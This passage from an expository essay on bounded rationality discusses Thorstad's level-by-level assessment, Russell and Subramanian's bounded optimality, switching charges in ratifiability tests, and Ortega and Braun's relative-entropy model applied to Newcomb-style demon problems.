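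Ortega and colleagues develop this into a model where the agent does not know when she will have to stop. Her program produces better and better answers, and which one she uses depends on when she is interrupted. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) applies a related idea to games. Each further step of reasoning about the other players takes more information processing, and a player stops when she has no capacity left. These models avoid the regress, but an agent who cannot represent the resources her reasoning uses cannot judge whether her program is best once they are counted, so only the observer could endorse it on that basis.

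Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level separately. He illustrates it with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Experiments suggest that they notice some risk of error, since they take longer over such puzzles than over versions without a tempting wrong answer. Thorstad argues that trusting a quick method can still be rational, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. He would call a bet on 10 cents irrational but the decision not to check the answer rational.

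Other theorists have denied that these verdicts can differ. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, and many have followed him in treating an act as rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. Frank Knight took the opposite view in 1921, writing that where thinking costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational." Thorstad thinks Knight's remark conflates a question about the act with a question about the procedure, each of which has an ordinary answer. He sees no need to solve an infinite series of problems at once, because the agent faces only the few levels at which she can actually choose.

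Thorstad's proposal fits the agent who paid 5 to compare her rivals. She should not have run the comparing program, but having run it, she should use the better rival. The proposal is harder to apply when the agent has not worked out what follows from her own information. A bet on 10 cents looks good to someone who has not done the arithmetic, but it is hopeless by the probabilities of someone who has. Thorstad's verdict on the bet seems to require the probabilities of the person who has done the arithmetic. By that standard, declining to answer in Halpern and Pass's prime-number game is always an irrational act, even when no affordable program could do better.

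### Leaving the selection to a designer

Someone else can select the program before the agent needs it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose *bounded optimality* as a standard for artificial intelligence. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program that its hardware could run would do better in its environment. The standard applies to programs rather than to single acts or pieces of reasoning, because designers control only programs.

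Russell and Subramanian reach this standard by rejecting two others. The first requires only that a program eventually find the right act, which is not much use, because a chess program could always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The second, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good, is that an agent maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. For a chess program with a time limit on each move, this could mean examining whichever positions will lead it to the best move it can find in time. But working out which positions those are may take longer than choosing a move. Russell and Subramanian conclude that this difficulty has no solution as long as one considers a single decision, though a designer can consider all the decisions that the program will make.

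In the earlier example, suppose comparing the two rivals costs 5 but the designer only has to do it once. If the program will run *n* times, comparing yields 14*n* − 5 and keeping the default yields 10*n*. Comparing is then worse for one run (9 against 10, as before), but better for two runs (23 against 20) and for a hundred (1,395 against 1,000).

Russell and Subramanian limit how much computing the agent can do rather than penalizing it for computing. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews both approaches, which go back to Rubinstein's and Neyman's work on automata. Under a limit, the agent does not have to weigh a penalty for thinking. It runs the program it has, because the designer has already allowed for the limit.

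The designer still has to find the program, and her time is limited too. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct optimal programs for some simple kinds of machine, and they illustrate this with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also construct programs that meet a weaker standard whatever the time limits turn out to be, so the designer doesn't have to know the limits in advance. For harder problems she may have to settle for a program that seems good enough, and she again has to decide when to stop looking. But she only has to do this work once for all the agents that use her program.

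In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, so the definitions don't cover predictors who read its program. When there is such a predictor, a designer may choose a program that does not endorse its own execution, such as the one-boxing program in Newcomb's problem, even if choosing it costs nothing.

### A charge for switching

An agent who knows what every program is worth may still have a reason to keep the one she has. Let U(Q | P) be the value of running program Q when the environment has responded to program P, and let c be the cost of switching. Then P passes the test if, for every rival Q:

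U(Q | P) − U(P | P) ≤ c

If c is zero, this is the ordinary ratifiability test applied to programs. Halpern and Pass point out that a charge for switching programs can turn approximate equilibria into exact ones. If the charge exceeds the ε that a player could gain by switching, the programs in an ε-equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium of the game with the charge included. In rock-paper-scissors with a small charge for randomising, a slightly larger charge for switching makes the even mixture an equilibrium again. Halpern and Pass find the switching charge most convincing when a designer gives everyone the equilibrium program, perhaps on a web page, and anyone who wants a different one has to write it.

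The Mean Demon case shows how large the charge must be. In it, the agent loses 50 or 100 if the demon has foreseen her act. Suppose again that using a chance device costs k.

| Program in use | What it earns | Best rival, given the same prediction | Passes if c is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act 1 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always act 2 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Act 1 with probability 2/3 | −33.3 − k | −33.3 | k |

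Each threshold is the amount by which the program falls short of its best rival. Gallow's graded measure of ratifiability records the same amount. Whether the program passes or fails depends on how the charge compares with this amount.

A program can pass the test without being a good one to have. If c is 100, a program that always chooses act 2 passes, although always choosing act 1 would lose only half as much. An agent who starts with either program will keep it, so which one it endorses depends on where it started. The test can also reject a better program and accept a worse one. If k and c are both 20, the 2/3 mixture is the only program that passes, and it earns −53.3, while always choosing act 1 fails and earns −50.

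In Newcomb's problem the same charge can make the agent rich. A program that takes one box passes once c reaches 1,000, because she could gain only 1,000 by overriding it. If the predictor has read the program and knows that she must pay c to override it, he can expect her to follow it, and she will probably find the million. A causal theorist would gladly arrange such a charge before the prediction. It would serve the same purpose as Meacham's binding but leave her able to change her mind.

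The charge gives the agent a reason to keep her program only if it is real. Someone who would lose $1,000 by overriding her program has a reason to keep it, but someone who simply ignores gains of less than $1,000 does not, even though her program passes a lenient test. A theorist who can set c freely can make any program pass, just as one who can set running costs freely can turn any strategy into an equilibrium.

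Even a real switching cost may justify keeping a program only for a while. Suppose the agent's program is worth 10 each time it runs, a rival is worth 12, and switching costs 5. If she will run the program only once or twice more, she should keep it, because switching would gain her at most 4, which is less than the cost. If she will run it three times, she should switch, because the gain of 6 exceeds the cost. Her program then fails the test even though it is worth as much per run as before.

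The two selection costs can also combine. If the default is worth 10, comparing the rivals worth 14 and 6 costs 3, and leaving the default costs another 2, then an agent who compares and switches ends up with 14 − 3 − 2 = 9, so she should keep the default. But if she has already made the comparison, the 3 is spent either way, and she should switch because 14 − 2 = 12 is more than 10. Someone who saw her keep the default could not tell which cost was responsible.

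### A charge that grows with the change

A fixed charge treats a slight adjustment like a complete change of program. Ortega and Braun instead use a charge that depends on how far the agent departs from a default policy, p₀. If she adopts the policy p, the size of the change is its *relative entropy*:

D = p(A₁) × log(p(A₁)/p₀(A₁)) + p(A₂) × log(p(A₂)/p₀(A₂)) + …

D is zero if she keeps the default and grows as her probabilities move away from that default. The logarithm follows from three assumptions: the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probabilities, less probable results cost more to reach, and making a change in two stages costs the same as making it all at once. Similar reasoning in physics gives the work needed to compress a gas into part of its container.

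The agent chooses p to make her expected utility minus D/β as large as possible. The number β sets how cheap it is to change, and the best policy is:

p(A) = p₀(A) × exp(βU(A)) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is close to zero, the penalty for change is very large and she keeps her default. As β grows, she puts more probability on the act with the highest utility. At intermediate values, she favours better acts but still gives the others some probability.

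Ortega and Braun take the utilities as given, but a predictor may respond to the agent's policy p. We then have to replace U(A) with U(A | p), the value of A when the environment has responded to p. A policy is *self-consistent* if it satisfies the formula with the utilities it produces. If the agent is using such a policy, it is the best one for her under those utilities, once the charge is included.

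If there are finitely many acts and the environment responds continuously to the policy, a self-consistent policy always exists. For any policy p, the formula gives the best policy against the environment's response to p. A small change in p changes the acts' utilities only slightly, so it also changes the best policy only slightly. The formula is therefore a continuous map from sets of probabilities over the acts to other such sets, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one policy unchanged, which makes that policy self-consistent. The graded charge makes the agent shift gradually between acts, whereas with a fixed charge she may jump from one to another when their values cross, and possibly no program passes.

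In the Mean Demon, suppose the default is to choose each act with probability one half and β is 0.02. Let p be the probability of act 1, and suppose the demon matches the agent's probabilities, as before. Then U(act 1 | p) is −50p and U(act 2 | p) is −100(1 − p), and the formula becomes:

p / (1 − p) = exp(0.02 × (100 − 150p)) = exp(2 − 3p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.57, which makes act 1 worth about −28.6 and act 2 about −42.9. The policy is therefore worth about −34.7, or −35.2 after a penalty of about 0.5 for departing from the default. Without the penalty, the policy would not be ratifiable, because always choosing act 1 would be better by about 6. But the penalty for moving from an even default to a single act is log 2/0.02, or about 34.7, which reduces the value of always choosing act 1 to −63.2.

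| β | Probability of act 1 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.66 |

As the cost of changing falls toward zero, the probability approaches 2/3, which is the only ratifiable mixture when nothing has a cost. Mixing removed the endorsement when using a chance device had a cost, but it does not do so here, because the cost is for moving away from the agent's default, which was already a mixture.

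She can also follow such a policy without comparing the acts. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent who draws options at random from her default and accepts each with a probability that is higher for better options. Against the Mean Demon, she could accept act 1 with probability 0.56 and act 2 with probability 0.42, and draw again after each rejection. She would then choose act 1 about 57% of the time. But the acceptance probabilities depend on what the acts are worth once the demon has responded to her policy, so she or someone else must work that out first.

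A self-consistent policy can be poor if the default is poor. If the default chooses act 2 with probability 0.9 and β is still 0.02, the self-consistent policy chooses act 1 with probability only about 0.27. It loses about 57 on average, which is worse than always choosing act 1. The agent still endorses it, because anything better is too far from her default. She could ask whether she should have had a different default, but the model doesn't include the cost of choosing one. There may also be several self-consistent policies. In the Nice Demon, where matching the prediction brings a reward, an agent with a high enough β can settle on almost always choosing act 1 or almost always choosing act 2.

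Ortega and Braun compare their model with *quantal response equilibrium*, which game theorists use for players who do not always choose their best act. In such an equilibrium, each player chooses better acts more often, and the players' probabilities must be consistent with one another. The probabilities follow Ortega and Braun's exponential formula in the special case where the default gives every act the same probability. Choosing act 1 with probability 0.57 is therefore also a quantal response to an opponent who matches the agent's probabilities.

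The equal default makes the result depend on how one counts the acts. Suppose the agent can carry out act 1 with either hand, and the demon doesn't care which she uses. An equal default over the three options gives act 1 a total probability of 2/3. Both acts are then worth the same, so she has no reason to depart from her default and chooses act 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 0.57, even though nothing that matters to her has changed. Critics have long made this kind of objection to such formulas. Ortega and Braun's version can avoid it by letting the two ways of doing act 1 share a default probability of one half, but this requires someone to decide that they count as the same act.

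The same probabilities can arise even when departing from a default doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Daniel McFadden showed that an agent will choose according to an exponential formula if she tries to pick the best act but misjudges each utility by a random amount drawn from a certain distribution. Such an agent might also choose act 1 against the Mean Demon 57% of the time. If someone corrected her estimates, she would see that act 1 was better and choose it every time, so she would not endorse the policy she had been following. An agent who does lose utility by departing from her default would keep that policy. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two agents apart.
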